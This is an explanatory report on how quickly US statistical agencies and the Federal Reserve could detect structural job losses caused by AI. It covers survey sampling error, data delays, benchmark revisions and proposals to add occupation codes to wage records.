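# How quickly institutions could detect structural job losses caused by AI

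## What has to be detected, and by whom

Structural displacement is a lasting loss of jobs in some kinds of work because the economy needs less of that work, regardless of the business cycle. Power looms did this to hand weavers. Artificial intelligence (AI) may do the same to many office workers. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Will we know when AI is taking our jobs?* that such losses could come quickly, while economists often learn of them late.

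The detection lag is the time from the start of structural job losses until an institution accepts that they are happening and what is causing them. Its length matters because the standard response to rising unemployment, cheaper credit, does little for people whose work nobody needs any more.

### Two kinds of unemployment

Cyclical unemployment comes from weak overall spending and fades when spending recovers. For example, a car plant drops its night shift when a recession cuts sales, then rehires the same people for the same jobs a year later. OpenStax's textbook chapter *21.4 What Causes Changes in Unemployment over the Long Run* uses the business cycle to explain why unemployment rises in recessions and falls in expansions, then turns to the unemployment that remains in good times. Some of that is frictional, meaning people are briefly between jobs, and the rest is structural.

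*Federal Reserve Economic Fundamentals*, a middle-school curriculum from Federal Reserve Education, describes a simple case. Morgan, a truck driver, looks for driving work for several months, realizes that she is structurally unemployed and decides to retrain as a web designer, "a job with a promising future." AI now does web design well, so even the standard remedy, retraining, depends on guessing which jobs will last.

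Displacement does not always raise the unemployment rate. A displaced driver may instead retire early or take a warehouse job at lower pay. Displacement can also happen without layoffs. If accounting firms stop recruiting juniors, the people harmed are graduates who would otherwise have been hired, and they will never know which offers they would have received.

A central bank responds to cyclical unemployment by lowering interest rates. Borrowing gets cheaper, households and firms spend more, and employers rehire. Lower rates would also raise spending in Morgan's case, but no haulage company would rehire her. The extra spending would go to workers and goods that are already scarce, so prices would rise. Morgan needs retraining, and an income while she retrains. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, applied this reasoning to AI in a 2026 speech. She argued that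 higher unemployment during a productivity boom may not indicate slack, so the central bank might be unable to reduce AI-caused unemployment without adding to inflation. Education and workforce policy may suit the problem better.

Policymakers can easily misdiagnose high unemployment. It normally means a weak economy, but *Employment Growth* (2009) observes that some industries are always shrinking while others grow, and workers have to move between them. Policymakers who mistake that movement for weak demand will stimulate the economy at the wrong time and create or worsen inflation, according to an analysis from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. A central bank that makes the opposite mistake, taking an ordinary recession for a technological upheaval, will leave interest rates too high and keep people out of work unnecessarily.

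### The quantities behind the diagnosis

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. If AI lets firms produce the same output with fewer people, productivity should rise, which is why productivity figures bear on a question about jobs. Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, in percent:

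output gap = 100 × (actual output − potential output) / potential output

An economy that produces $98 billion when it could produce $100 billion has an output gap of −2 percent. A negative gap means the economy has slack, or idle people and machines that more spending would put to work. The corresponding idea for labor is the natural rate of unemployment, the rate consistent with stable inflation.

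Economists can't observe potential output or the natural rate of unemployment, so they estimate them from the behavior of output, unemployment and inflation. Their diagnosis depends on these estimates, because the same published unemployment rate can reflect different amounts of slack. Suppose unemployment rises from 4 to 6 percent. If the natural rate is still 4 percent, two percentage points are slack and lower interest rates are appropriate. If displacement has raised the natural rate to 6 percent, there is no slack.

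Real-time data are the figures available to policymakers when they made a decision, before later revisions. A historian who uses today's database sees revised numbers that nobody had at the time, and may blame a central bank for missing something that was not yet visible in the data.

### The institutions

The monthly jobs report from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the US Department of Labor, draws on two surveys (BLS, *The Employment Situation*, 2026, technical note). The household survey (the Current Population Survey, or CPS), which the Census Bureau conducts for the BLS, samples about 60,000 households and is the source of the unemployment rate. The payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics, or CES) samples about 119,000 businesses and government agencies and is the source of the headline job count.

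The Bureau of Economic Analysis, part of the Department of Commerce like the Census Bureau, compiles gross domestic product, the value of what the economy produces. The BLS calculates labor productivity by dividing output figures based on that work by hours worked, so errors in either output or hours affect the productivity figures.

The Federal Reserve's main role is to judge how much of any rise in unemployment is slack and to act on that judgment, because Congress has charged it with maximum employment and stable prices. Its chairman, Kevin Warsh, has set up a task force on AI and the economy's efficiency. At the task force's November conference, Warsh said that AI could lead to widespread job loss and that Fed staff had begun to evaluate scenarios (Rugaber, 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). The Congressional Budget Office publishes its own estimates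 of potential output and the natural rate of unemployment.

None of these bodies is responsible for declaring that structural displacement has begun. For recessions, a committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private organization, dates the beginning and end. Displacement is recognized more informally, as opinion shifts among staff economists, rate-setters and academics, so the end of the detection lag is hard to date.

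Other rich countries divide the work in roughly the same way. Britain's Office for National Statistics produces both the labor market figures and the national accounts, and the Bank of England sets interest rates. In the euro area, national offices collect the data, and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, compiles them on a common basis. The European Central Bank sets one monetary policy for all members, and job losses confined to one small country would barely change the area-wide totals. All of these systems face the same difficulty with AI. Yank-Jacobs quotes Pedro Serodio, an economist who has studied AI's effect on British jobs, as warning that aggregate figures may take a long time to reflect what is happening, because statistical systems do not track month by month how AI reallocates tasks.

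### From a lost job to an accepted cause

Suppose an insurance company gives its claims work to an AI system in March, lays off some of its claims handlers and leaves other posts empty. Six things have to happen before an institution can say that AI is displacing claims handlers.

1. **The job is lost or never filled.** Layoffs are at least visible to the people who suffer them. A vacancy that the company quietly withdraws leaves nobody to count.
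2. **An agency publishes a figure that covers the loss.** The claims handlers become a tiny part of a total for the insurance industry.
3. **The agency revises the figure.** Late survey answers come in over the next two months, and once a year the BLS corrects its job counts to near-complete tax records, a step known as the benchmark revision.
4. **Economists tell a trend from noise.** One poor month for insurers may be chance, and so may three.
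5. **They judge the kind of unemployment.** The claims handlers may be waiting for business to pick up, or their occupation may be shrinking for good.
6. **They identify the cause.** AI is one candidate. Offshoring, a merger and high interest rates are others.

In practice the stages overlap. Economists argue about causes long before the data are last revised, and a central bank may act on a guess. The stages also differ greatly in length. Publication takes weeks, but it often takes years to distinguish a change in trend productivity growth (the lasting rate beneath the short-run swings) from ordinary ups and downs. Williams (2026) calls this difficulty "the recognition problem" in *Productivity Growth and the Challenge of Real-Time Policymaking*.

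Detecting a change in employment does not show that AI caused it. The BLS could be certain that insurers employ a tenth fewer claims handlers than two years ago and still have no evidence about why. Yank-Jacobs points out that if a technology sector loses 57,000 jobs in a year, it does not follow that AI coding agents displaced 57,000 software developers. The cause may remain unclear even years later. Economists still disagree about the effects of offshoring, factory automation and the surge in Chinese imports, according to one of Anthropic's economic reports, and studies of AI's effect on jobs have the same problem with more recent data.

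How much attribution matters depends on the decision. A government can pay for retraining without knowing whether software or imports caused the job losses. A forecaster needs to know the cause, because a wave of mergers ends, while a technology that keeps improving may eliminate jobs in other occupations.

### The United States in late 2026

The jobs report of December 4, 2026 can be explained in several ways. Employers shed 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of roughly 90,000, yet the unemployment rate fell to 4.0 percent, the lowest since January 2025 (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*). The rate had been 4.5 percent a year earlier (Carbonaro 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*).

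The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, so it can fall when people stop looking for work. In October the BLS estimated that 7.07 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.68 million, a rate of 4.1 percent. *'Welcome to the new zero'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in November the labor force shrank by 178,000 while employment in the household survey rose by 22,000. The number of unemployed people fell by 200,000 as a result, to about 6.87 million, and the rate fell to 4.0 percent. Almost all of that drop came from the smaller labor force.

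Some of this may be noise. The BLS treats a monthly change in the payroll count as statistically significant only if it reaches about 122,000, so a loss of 6,000 is statistically indistinguishable from zero and from the gain of 90,000 that economists had expected. Revisions also make a single month's figure unreliable. The BLS first estimated September's job growth at 29,000, then revised it to 60,000 and, in December, to 3,000.

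Breakeven job growth is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to hold unemployment steady. For decades it was about 100,000, according to Justin Wolfers (2026, *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?*), but it has fallen because baby boomers are retiring and net migration turned negative in 2025. Current estimates range from 77,000 a month at the Kansas City Fed to slightly below zero at the Dallas Fed, with two Washington think tanks at 20,000 and the Federal Reserve Board's staff at 5,000. Job growth averaged 47,000 over the three months to November, which is too little to hold unemployment steady by the Kansas City estimate but more than enough by the others. Unemployment fell, which favors the lower estimates.

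The job loss could also be cyclical. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* takes it as a sign that employers may be starting to pull back under high interest rates and inflation, and Gould, in *A weakening labor market*, also sees weakness. But economic growth has been stronger than expected and inflation is persistent, and Brown reports that the Federal Reserve is widely expected to raise interest rates again in December. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that Carl Weinberg, the chief economist of High Frequency Economics, called the same jobs report "awesomely strong" and argued that the economy creates few jobs because few idle people remain to fill them.

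AI could be part of the reason. Andrew Husby of the bank BNP Paribas, whom Rainey also quotes, sees a "new normal" of slow job growth in which productivity makes up more of the difference, which is roughly what early displacement would look like. People out of work for 27 weeks or more make up 28 percent of the unemployed, which one economist calculates is the highest share outside a recession since 1950. Employment in the information industry fell in August, September and October. Kitco's *Fed's Cook says AI triggering big changes, sees possible short-term unemployment rise* (2026) reports that Cook expected unemployment to rise and labor force participation to fall in the early stages, when "job displacement may precede job creation." Participation did dip in November, to 61.8 percent, but unemployment has fallen, and retirement would also lower participation. Professional and business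 services, a sector with a lot of office work that AI can do, added 269,000 jobs between October 2025 and October 2026. Rainey also credits investment in AI with helping manufacturing employment to grow.

The case for large-scale displacement is therefore weak, and the shrinking labor force explains most of the odd combination of falling payrolls and falling unemployment. It would also make modest displacement hard to detect, because fewer newcomers are looking for the jobs that disappear. The pre-pandemic relationship between hiring and unemployment has already become a less reliable guide. *Does Improved Jobs Growth Signal a Labor Market Turnaround?* (Davidson, 2026) cites a calculation by John O'Trakoun of the Richmond Fed that, based on pre-pandemic relationships, the hiring rates of late 2025 and early 2026 should have come with unemployment of between 6 and 10 percent. The actual rate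 was between 4.1 and 4.4 percent.

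## How a lost job reaches the official statistics

Suppose the insurance company in the earlier example lays off a claims handler named Ruth on Friday, March 20, 2026. The same week, a manager there drops a plan to recruit a trainee from among those graduating in May. AI has removed two jobs. Ruth's job loss will eventually show up in most of the official sources, usually as that of an anonymous insurance worker, but the loss of the trainee post will hardly show up at all.

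### Ruth's layoff

The quickest record is Ruth's claim for unemployment benefits, because states report claims to the Department of Labor every week. But she may not file one. Some workers are ineligible and others do not know that they qualify, according to Beech's guide to the federal sources, *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). In some years most unemployed people did not apply. Larger employers must also give advance notice of mass layoffs, but the notices go to state and local governments, which do not share them with the federal government.

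Ruth may next appear in the household survey, if her household is in the sample. Interviewers ask about the week that includes the 12th of the month. Ruth was still at work that week in March, so she first counts as unemployed in the April figures, which the BLS publishes in early May, about seven weeks after her layoff. She does not count as unemployed if she has given up looking or taken a warehouse job. The interviewer also records her last occupation. Every second January, the BLS adds questions for people who have lost long-held jobs. The last round was due in January 2026, so the next chance to record Ruth as a displaced worker is in January 2028.

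For the payroll survey, the company reports how many people it paid in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so its count also drops in April. The BLS records the loss under the insurance industry. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) covers the whole calendar month, so it counts Ruth among March's layoffs. The BLS publishes that total about five weeks after the month ends.

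Tax records are slower but far more complete. Nearly every employer reports its headcount and wages to the state each quarter for unemployment insurance, and the BLS compiles these reports into the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW). Its headcounts also cover the pay period that includes the 12th of the month, so Ruth is still counted in March, the last month of the first quarter. She drops out of the count in the second quarter, and those figures come out near the end of the year.

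The same employers report each worker's pay. The Census Bureau uses those reports to build the Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) records, which link workers to employers through Social Security numbers. A researcher with access to these records could see Ruth's move to the warehouse and how it changed her pay.

If an insurer cuts a claims handler's job, only the Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) would record the employer's loss by occupation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles them by asking employers how many people they have in each occupation, and it would publish the 2026 results in the spring of 2027. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI and, since 2025, whether AI is raising or lowering their employment. If the insurer is in the sample and answers, this survey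 is the only place where it might give AI as the reason for the loss.

### The post that nobody advertised

For JOLTS, the BLS counts a job opening only if the employer is actively recruiting from outside. A manager who drops a plan to hire before advertising the job has no opening to report. The payroll survey and the tax records show one fewer insurance employee than if the manager had hired someone, but nobody can see that difference in them because they cover only actual employment.

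The graduate who would have got the job may appear in the household survey as unemployed, with no previous occupation because this would have been their first job. If the graduate works in a coffee shop or stays at university instead, the survey does not count them as unemployed. The LEHD records offer the best chance of detecting the missing hire. The Census Bureau uses them to publish the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which include hires by industry and age, so the indicators would show a fall in insurers' hiring of young people. The bureau has also begun to study graduates directly. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a bureau working paper, estimates that among new graduates with the most AI-exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent.

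Slower hiring is harder to see than layoffs, and it may also be the more common form of job loss so far. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a July Senate hearing at which Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center, said that the data on young workers in exposed fields look more like slower hiring than layoffs. She added that some of the slowdown may have begun before the major generative AI models came out. She also wrote in her testimony that about 95 percent of AI-using firms report no change in total employment. An insurer that used AI instead of hiring a trainee could accurately report no change.

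### The sources side by side

Most of the figures below come from three sources: Beech; *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress; and *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag's essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank.

| Source | Frequency | Delay | Size | Occupation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
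| Household survey (CPS) | Monthly | About 3 weeks | About 60,000 households | Yes, with few people in each |
| Payroll survey (CES) | Monthly | Under a month | About 119,000 businesses and agencies | No |
| JOLTS | Monthly | About 5 weeks | About 16,000 establishments | No |
| QCEW | Quarterly | About 5 months | Nearly all employers | No |
| OEWS | Yearly | 6 to 11 months | Hundreds of thousands of employers, over three years | Yes |
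| LEHD | Quarterly | 4 to 6 months, or about 9 by Goldschlag's count | Nearly all wage and salary workers | No |
| Business survey on AI use (BTOS) | Every two weeks | Under a month | About 200,000 firms at a time, of which 10 to 15 percent reply | No |

Sources built on employers' reports don't cover people who work for themselves. If Ruth goes freelance, the household survey may still include her, and tax returns will show her income a year or more later.

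### Industry without occupation

The payroll survey, JOLTS, the QCEW and the LEHD records all sort jobs by what the employer produces, whereas displacement affects particular kinds of work. If an insurer replaces forty claims handlers with forty salespeople, employment in the insurance industry does not change, and neither does any figure that the BLS publishes about it within the month.

An industry's employment figures can change even when the work stays the same. In the 1990s, American factories contracted out a good deal of production work to staffing companies. The workers were still on the factory floor, but they were now counted in the employment services industry. According to the Congressional Research Service, the shift was large enough to affect whether measured production jobs in manufacturing rose or fell.

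The OEWS records occupation in great detail, but the BLS did not design it for comparing one year with the next. Each estimate combines three years of employers' answers. Suppose claims handling employed 100 people per thousand insurance workers for two years and then dropped to 70. If the BLS weighted the three years equally, it would publish an average of 90, and a 30 percent loss would look like 10 percent. The actual method is more complicated, but older answers still make recent changes look smaller. For this reason, the Congressional Research Service advises that the data can show changes only over three-year periods, and Brookings' *Measuring a dynamic economy* warns that the series is not reliable for analysis over time at all.

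People still compare OEWS estimates from one year to the next. JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles* reports that employment in 18 AI-exposed occupations fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries, the drop was 1.6 percent. But each OEWS estimate combines three years of survey responses, and consecutive estimates share about two of those years. Although these occupations may well be shrinking, the comparison is a poor guide to how fast or when any decline happened.

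The list of occupations also goes out of date between revisions. The BLS counted data scientists under "Mathematical Occupations – All Other" until 2018, when they got their own category. The next revision takes effect in 2028. Until then, new kinds of work that AI creates will be counted in leftover categories, so it will be easier to count lost claims-handling jobs than the new jobs that don't yet have their own category.

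To find out whether AI-exposed work is shrinking, economists combine occupational employment figures with scores for AI exposure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published an official grouping, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, in August 2026. Many researchers build their own scores from O*NET, the Labor Department's database of what people do in each occupation. Beech notes that O*NET's entries are based on an average of only 71 observations per occupation and that some of the data go back to 2006. Better scores would help, but economists would still need a timely count of the workers in each occupation, and only the household survey provides one every month.

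### How few people the household survey reaches

An estimate from a sample differs from the truth by chance. The usual measure of that difference is the standard error. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p are unemployed, it is:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For an occupation with 500 workers in the sample and true unemployment of 4 percent, the standard error is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 500) = 0.0088, or about 0.9 percentage points. About 95 percent of samples would give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, or between 2.2 and 5.8 percent. If unemployment in the occupation jumped to 6 percent, the new estimate would typically fall just outside the range expected from chance alone.

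Even that is generous, because nobody knows that the true rate was 4 percent last month. An economist has to compare two uncertain estimates, and for two separate samples of 500 the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points. A rise of 2 points is less than one and a half times that, so it could easily be luck. (In practice about three-quarters of the sampled households stay in the survey from one month to the next, which makes the comparison somewhat steadier.)

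The survey samples 60,000 of the a little over 130 million households in the United States, or about one in 2,200. Roughly a third of those sampled do not respond, which leaves about one in 3,300. At that rate, the survey reaches about 500 of the country's roughly 1.65 million software developers and about 90 of its roughly 300,000 claims adjusters, examiners and investigators.

With 90 claims handlers in the sample, the standard error of their unemployment rate is 2.1 percentage points. The sample would contain three or four unemployed claims handlers at 4 percent unemployment and five or six at 6 percent, a difference of about two people. If one in ten claims handlers is under 26, the survey covers only nine in that age group nationwide. Goldschlag therefore considers the household survey unsuitable for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25, who are at the center of the debate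 about AI and entry-level jobs.

The formula also understates the standard error, because the Census Bureau does not draw a simple random sample. To reduce interviewers' travel, it selects areas and then households within them, and it interviews everyone of working age in each household. People who live together or nearby tend to be similar, and some work for the same employer, so each additional neighbor adds less information than a stranger from another state would. Statisticians measure this with the design effect, which is the variance of an estimate (the square of its standard error) under the real design divided by its variance under simple random sampling. If the design effect were 1.5, the 90 claims handlers would provide only as much information as 60 drawn by simple random sampling, and the standard error would rise from 2.1 points to 2.5.

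Pooling several months of data makes the estimate more precise. Twelve months of data on claims handlers would give about 1,080 answers and a standard error of 0.6 points if the answers were independent, but the same households answer repeatedly, so the true error is larger. More importantly, the economist would have to wait a year, and the average would include months before the layoffs as well as after. The Census Bureau's American Community Survey has far more respondents and also records occupation, but its results are published only once a year.

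The household survey could easily miss the near-disappearance of a single occupation, but it could quickly detect widespread job losses across office work, at least if the people who lost their jobs kept looking for new ones. The most AI-exposed fifth of the labor force would account for about 10,000 people in the monthly sample, and the standard error of their unemployment rate would be roughly 0.2 percentage points. A rise in that rate from 4 to 6 percent would be unmistakable within a month.

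### When people stop answering

The share of sampled households that responded to the American household survey fell from about nine in ten in the early 2010s to fewer than seven in ten by 2025. Having fewer responses raises the standard error by about 15 percent, but the larger risk is that the people who do not answer differ from those who do.

If true unemployment were 6 percent, and 70 percent of employed people but only 60 percent of unemployed people responded to the survey, the measured rate would be 5.2 percent. A larger sample would reduce random error but not this bias. The Census Bureau weights responses to match the population by characteristics such as age and sex, but this corrects the bias only if respondents and nonrespondents in each group, such as young men, are about equally likely to be unemployed.

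Falling response rates can interrupt the official statistics, as they did in Britain. The response rate of its Labour Force Survey, the counterpart of the American household survey, fell from about two in five before the pandemic to less than one in five by the summer of 2023. That October the Office for National Statistics suspended the survey's estimates. It published experimental figures instead, using payroll tax records and benefit claims to extrapolate from older estimates, and resumed the survey's estimates in February 2024 with warnings about their quality. For several months the Bank of England had to set interest rates without its usual measure of unemployment. The payroll tax records remained reliable, and they arrive monthly, much sooner than the American ones. But British employers do not report occupations in them either, so an analyst could have seen that insurers employed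 fewer people without seeing which occupations had lost jobs.

American employers have also become less willing to respond to surveys. This has little effect on the QCEW because the law requires nearly all employers to file the tax reports it is based on. The surveys published first depend much more on employers' goodwill, which politics may be reducing. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) quotes Keith Sonderling, the acting labor secretary, as saying that "a lot of people don't trust BLS anymore", which he attributes to a large downward revision of job growth. In 2025 President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, accusing her without evidence of rigging the figures. The Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a longtime BLS economist, as commissioner in August 2026.

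### Adding occupation to wage records

Employers already send the states a quarterly list of their workers and what they paid them. The most promising fix is to add an occupation code for each worker. The government's count of claims handlers would then be based on nearly all 300,000 of them instead of 90. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) recommends this over adding questions to JOLTS, and Palagashvili also asked for it at the Senate hearing. Washington State has begun requiring occupation codes, and a growing number of states collect extra details such as job titles or hours.

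The states run unemployment insurance, however, so the federal government has little direct say over what they collect. It could pass a law requiring the new fields, pay states to modernize their systems, or write a standard that states could choose to adopt. Employers would also have extra work, because a payroll system may list Ruth as "Associate II" and somebody would have to match that title to an official occupation. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests that language models could help with the matching, which seems reasonable.

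Goldschlag describes a second route, which uses the occupations Americans write on their income tax returns. Researchers have already turned these entries into a large database that the Census Bureau could match to the LEHD records. This would spare employers the work, but it would take time to validate. Because people file once a year, Ruth might also remain a claims handler in the data long after she had started at the warehouse.

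Neither route is fast. According to Goldschlag, figures derived from wage records are published about nine months late. He proposes combining them with the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database that receives employers' reports within weeks. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and the states pass the reports on at least twice a month. If occupations were added, the directory could show within a month or two that insurers had stopped hiring claims trainees. This is the only proposal that would quickly reveal unadvertised posts, but it would require new data-sharing agreements.

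### A larger household survey, and one that asks about AI

In September 2025, economists including Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen and Daron Acemoglu asked the labor secretary for a larger household survey. The government last enlarged the sample in 2001, from 50,000 households to 60,000, according to their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Letter to Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer*, 2025).

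Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so enlarging the survey is an expensive way to make it more precise. Another 20 percent increase in the sample would reduce the standard error for claims handlers from 2.1 percentage points to 1.9. For a rise from 4 to 6 percent to reach two standard errors in a comparison of two months, the survey would need about 950 claims handlers a month. With a design effect of 1.5, it would need about 1,400, which means surveying nearly a million households. A moderate expansion would still be worthwhile for broader groups, such as young graduates in office jobs, and it would offset some of the decline in responses.

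The same letter asks for a supplement on AI, and the Foundation for American Innovation has drafted one. Every month interviewers would ask whether people use generative AI for work, how often, and whether their employer provides it. Once a year they would ask more questions, including whether AI had changed the size of the respondent's immediate team in the past six months. Because the same survey records employment and hours, researchers could compare both for people who use AI and people who do not.

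The survey would provide less information about displacement. Its draft puts the question about team size only to employed people who use generative AI at work, so an interviewer would not ask Ruth. People who are asked may not know why a colleague left, or that a manager had planned to hire someone. Goldschlag argues that surveys of workers are generally poorly suited to finding out why layoffs happen.

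### Asking employers about AI

Employers ought to know why they cut jobs. In a letter of March 5, nine senators from both parties urged the Labor Department and the Census Bureau to add questions to JOLTS about the occupations and wages of people who are hired or leave (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also wanted employers to report how many hires, job postings and layoffs were directly related to AI.

Only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete JOLTS each month, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which fears that a longer form would reduce that number further. Dividing the answers among hundreds of occupations would leave very few for each. Goldschlag also opposes adding occupation to the survey, because wage records could provide that information from much larger samples, but he would ask employers whether they use AI and perhaps how many hires and separations resulted from it.

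Employers' answers about whether AI caused a layoff would need careful handling. An employer may blame AI for layoffs caused by weak sales, because AI sounds more forward-looking, or may keep quiet about it to avoid alarming the remaining staff. Even an honest employer sees only part of the effect. The BLS used to ask employers what caused their mass layoffs, and from 2004 to 2011 they attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to work moving abroad. Later studies of the period compared industries more and less exposed to Chinese imports, and associated those imports with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The two figures measure different things. A furniture maker that loses its customers to a Chinese competitor has not moved any work abroad, and its owner may see only falling orders. An insurer that loses business to a rival with better AI may likewise see only falling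 sales.

The wording of a survey question also affects the measured rate of AI use. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its question from whether businesses used AI "in the production of goods and services" to whether they used it in "any business function", and the share that said yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Across the surveys and private measures that Goldschlag compares, estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 range from 9 to 78 percent.

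The Census Bureau holds both the answers about AI use and the LEHD records, but Beech notes that it has not linked the two. Linking them would require no new questions and would let researchers see whether businesses that use AI hire fewer young people than similar businesses that don't, without relying on anyone's explanation. The comparison would show whether there was a difference, but not whether AI caused it, because firms that adopt AI may be expanding or reorganizing at the same time.

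### The Labor Department turns to technology firms

Sonderling told Axios in August 2026 that "the government does not have the data." He said that large technology companies had it, and that his department had signed memorandums of understanding with many of them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were among those sharing data about how businesses use AI and where they expect adoption to go. Sonderling promised to publish the findings.

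The data are meant for an AI Workforce Research Hub, which the administration's AI Action Plan called for in 2025. The Department of Labor's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners, including the recruitment sites LinkedIn and Indeed and large employers such as Walmart. In the spring of 2026 the department's chief innovation officer told FedScoop that a portal combining public and private data would open in "the coming months". In August, Beech still described the hub as a plan.

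Private records are large and quickly available, and an AI company can see things that surveys don't cover, such as a sudden increase in the insurance claims its systems process. But the company cannot tell whether Ruth lost her job, moved to another department or now handles the difficult cases. To find out, somebody would have to match the company's customers to their employment records. Goldschlag believes the statistical agencies could do this under their existing privacy protections.

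Participation is voluntary, and The Conference Board's business briefing *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing* warns that companies where the effects on workers are most sensitive may decline. The AI companies also have a commercial interest in how the public sees those effects. A company can stop sharing data at any time, which is a serious weakness in a series that economists would need to compare over many years.

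### What Congress has paid for

Three bills in Congress would provide more data on AI and jobs. The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, dated December 2025 in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, 2025), would add questions about AI to federal surveys and set up the research hub by law. It would also require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026) would create a framework for AI providers to share aggregated usage data voluntarily. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies to report layoffs, hiring and unfilled positions that were substantially due to AI. Only this third bill expressly covers unfilled positions, and it would capture a dropped hiring plan only if the employer regarded it as an unfilled position. The first two bills were still proposals in August 2026, and the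 third was before Congress in May.

In a sentence of the explanatory statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, Congress "encourages" the BLS to evaluate AI's impact on the economy, including job loss, creation and displacement. The sentence specifies no survey and provides no money. The nine senators cited it in their March letter, which a Labor Department spokesperson told FedScoop the department was reviewing. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the department develop common standards for states' wage records. Before anyone could count the claims handlers, the states would have to adopt those standards and employers would have to start filling in the new fields.

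## How much the first figures are later revised

Until wage records include occupations, economists have to look for AI displacement in figures that agencies already publish and then keep revising. The BLS revises a typical month's job count four times within about two years, and a productivity figure can change for five years or more. Many of these revisions are as large as the effect economists are trying to detect.

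### Late answers

The BLS usually publishes the payroll survey's mid-month count on the first Friday of the next month. BLS economists Manning and Mance write in *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics* that this leaves 9 to 16 days to collect answers. Employers that pay staff monthly may not have finished their payroll by then.

The BLS keeps collecting answers for another six weeks and publishes a second and a third estimate in the following two months. Each time it also recalculates the seasonal adjustment, which removes regular patterns such as Christmas hiring. This process produced the large swings in the estimate for September 2026. The later estimates correct for employers who answer late, but they can't correct for those who never answer or whom the BLS has not yet found.

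### Firms that open and close

A new firm takes 7 to 9 months to appear on the list from which the BLS draws its sample, and Manning and Mance estimate that it takes at least a year to start collecting data from the firm. Firms that close stop answering the survey, but so do plenty of firms that are still in business, so at first the BLS often can't tell the two apart.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses a birth-death model to account for business openings and closings that its survey misses. *CES Net Birth/Death Model* describes two steps. For example, 50 insurance agencies with 1,000 employees might close in April while 50 new ones open and hire 980 people. First, the BLS treats the closed agencies, which no longer respond, as if they were still open and growing at the same rate as the agencies that respond. If that rate is 1 percent, it counts 1,010 jobs at the closed agencies in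 place of the 980 at the new ones, an overcount of only 30. Second, it forecasts the remaining error from the past five years of errors and corrects for it. This works well in normal times because, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) notes, openings and closings follow predictable patterns over the year.

AI could break the pattern. Suppose the 50 new agencies use AI for most of the paperwork and hire only 600 people. The BLS would still count 1,010 jobs at the closed agencies, subtract the usual 30 and arrive at 980, which is 380 too many. If AI instead made it much easier to start a business, new firms might hire more people than the old pattern implies, and the BLS would count too few jobs.

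The think tank CEPR observes that the model tends to be far off at turning points in the economy. To reduce such errors, the BLS began using current survey answers in the forecast, along with past data, in January 2026. The change should help in an ordinary recession, when new and old firms suffer together. It would probably help less if AI changed hiring at new firms but not at established ones, because the current answers come from established firms.

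The two monthly revisions do not correct any such error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Birth-Death Model Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the forecast for a given month stays the same through all three estimates.

### The yearly correction to tax records

In the benchmark revision, the BLS replaces its survey-based job count for March with one taken mostly from employers' tax records. The bureau announces a preliminary estimate of the correction in August or September and makes the correction the following February.

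| Job count for | Preliminary revision | Final revision |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | −818,000 | −598,000 |
| March 2025 | −911,000 | −862,000 |
| March 2026 | −79,000 | Due in February 2027 |

These figures are not seasonally adjusted. The seasonally adjusted final revisions were −589,000 jobs for 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and −898,000 for 2025, according to a news report from the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The revision for March 2025 was 0.5 percent of employment. Revisions over the previous ten years had averaged 0.2 percent in either direction, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026).

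The preliminary 2025 revision removed about half of the job growth that monthly reports had shown for the year to March 2025. The manufacturers' association NAM calculates in *U.S. Job Gains Revised Down by Nearly 1 Million* that the revision cut the gain from 1.76 million jobs, or about 147,000 a month, to 847,000, or about 71,000 a month. The correction entered the official series in February 2026, 22 months after the start of the period it covered.

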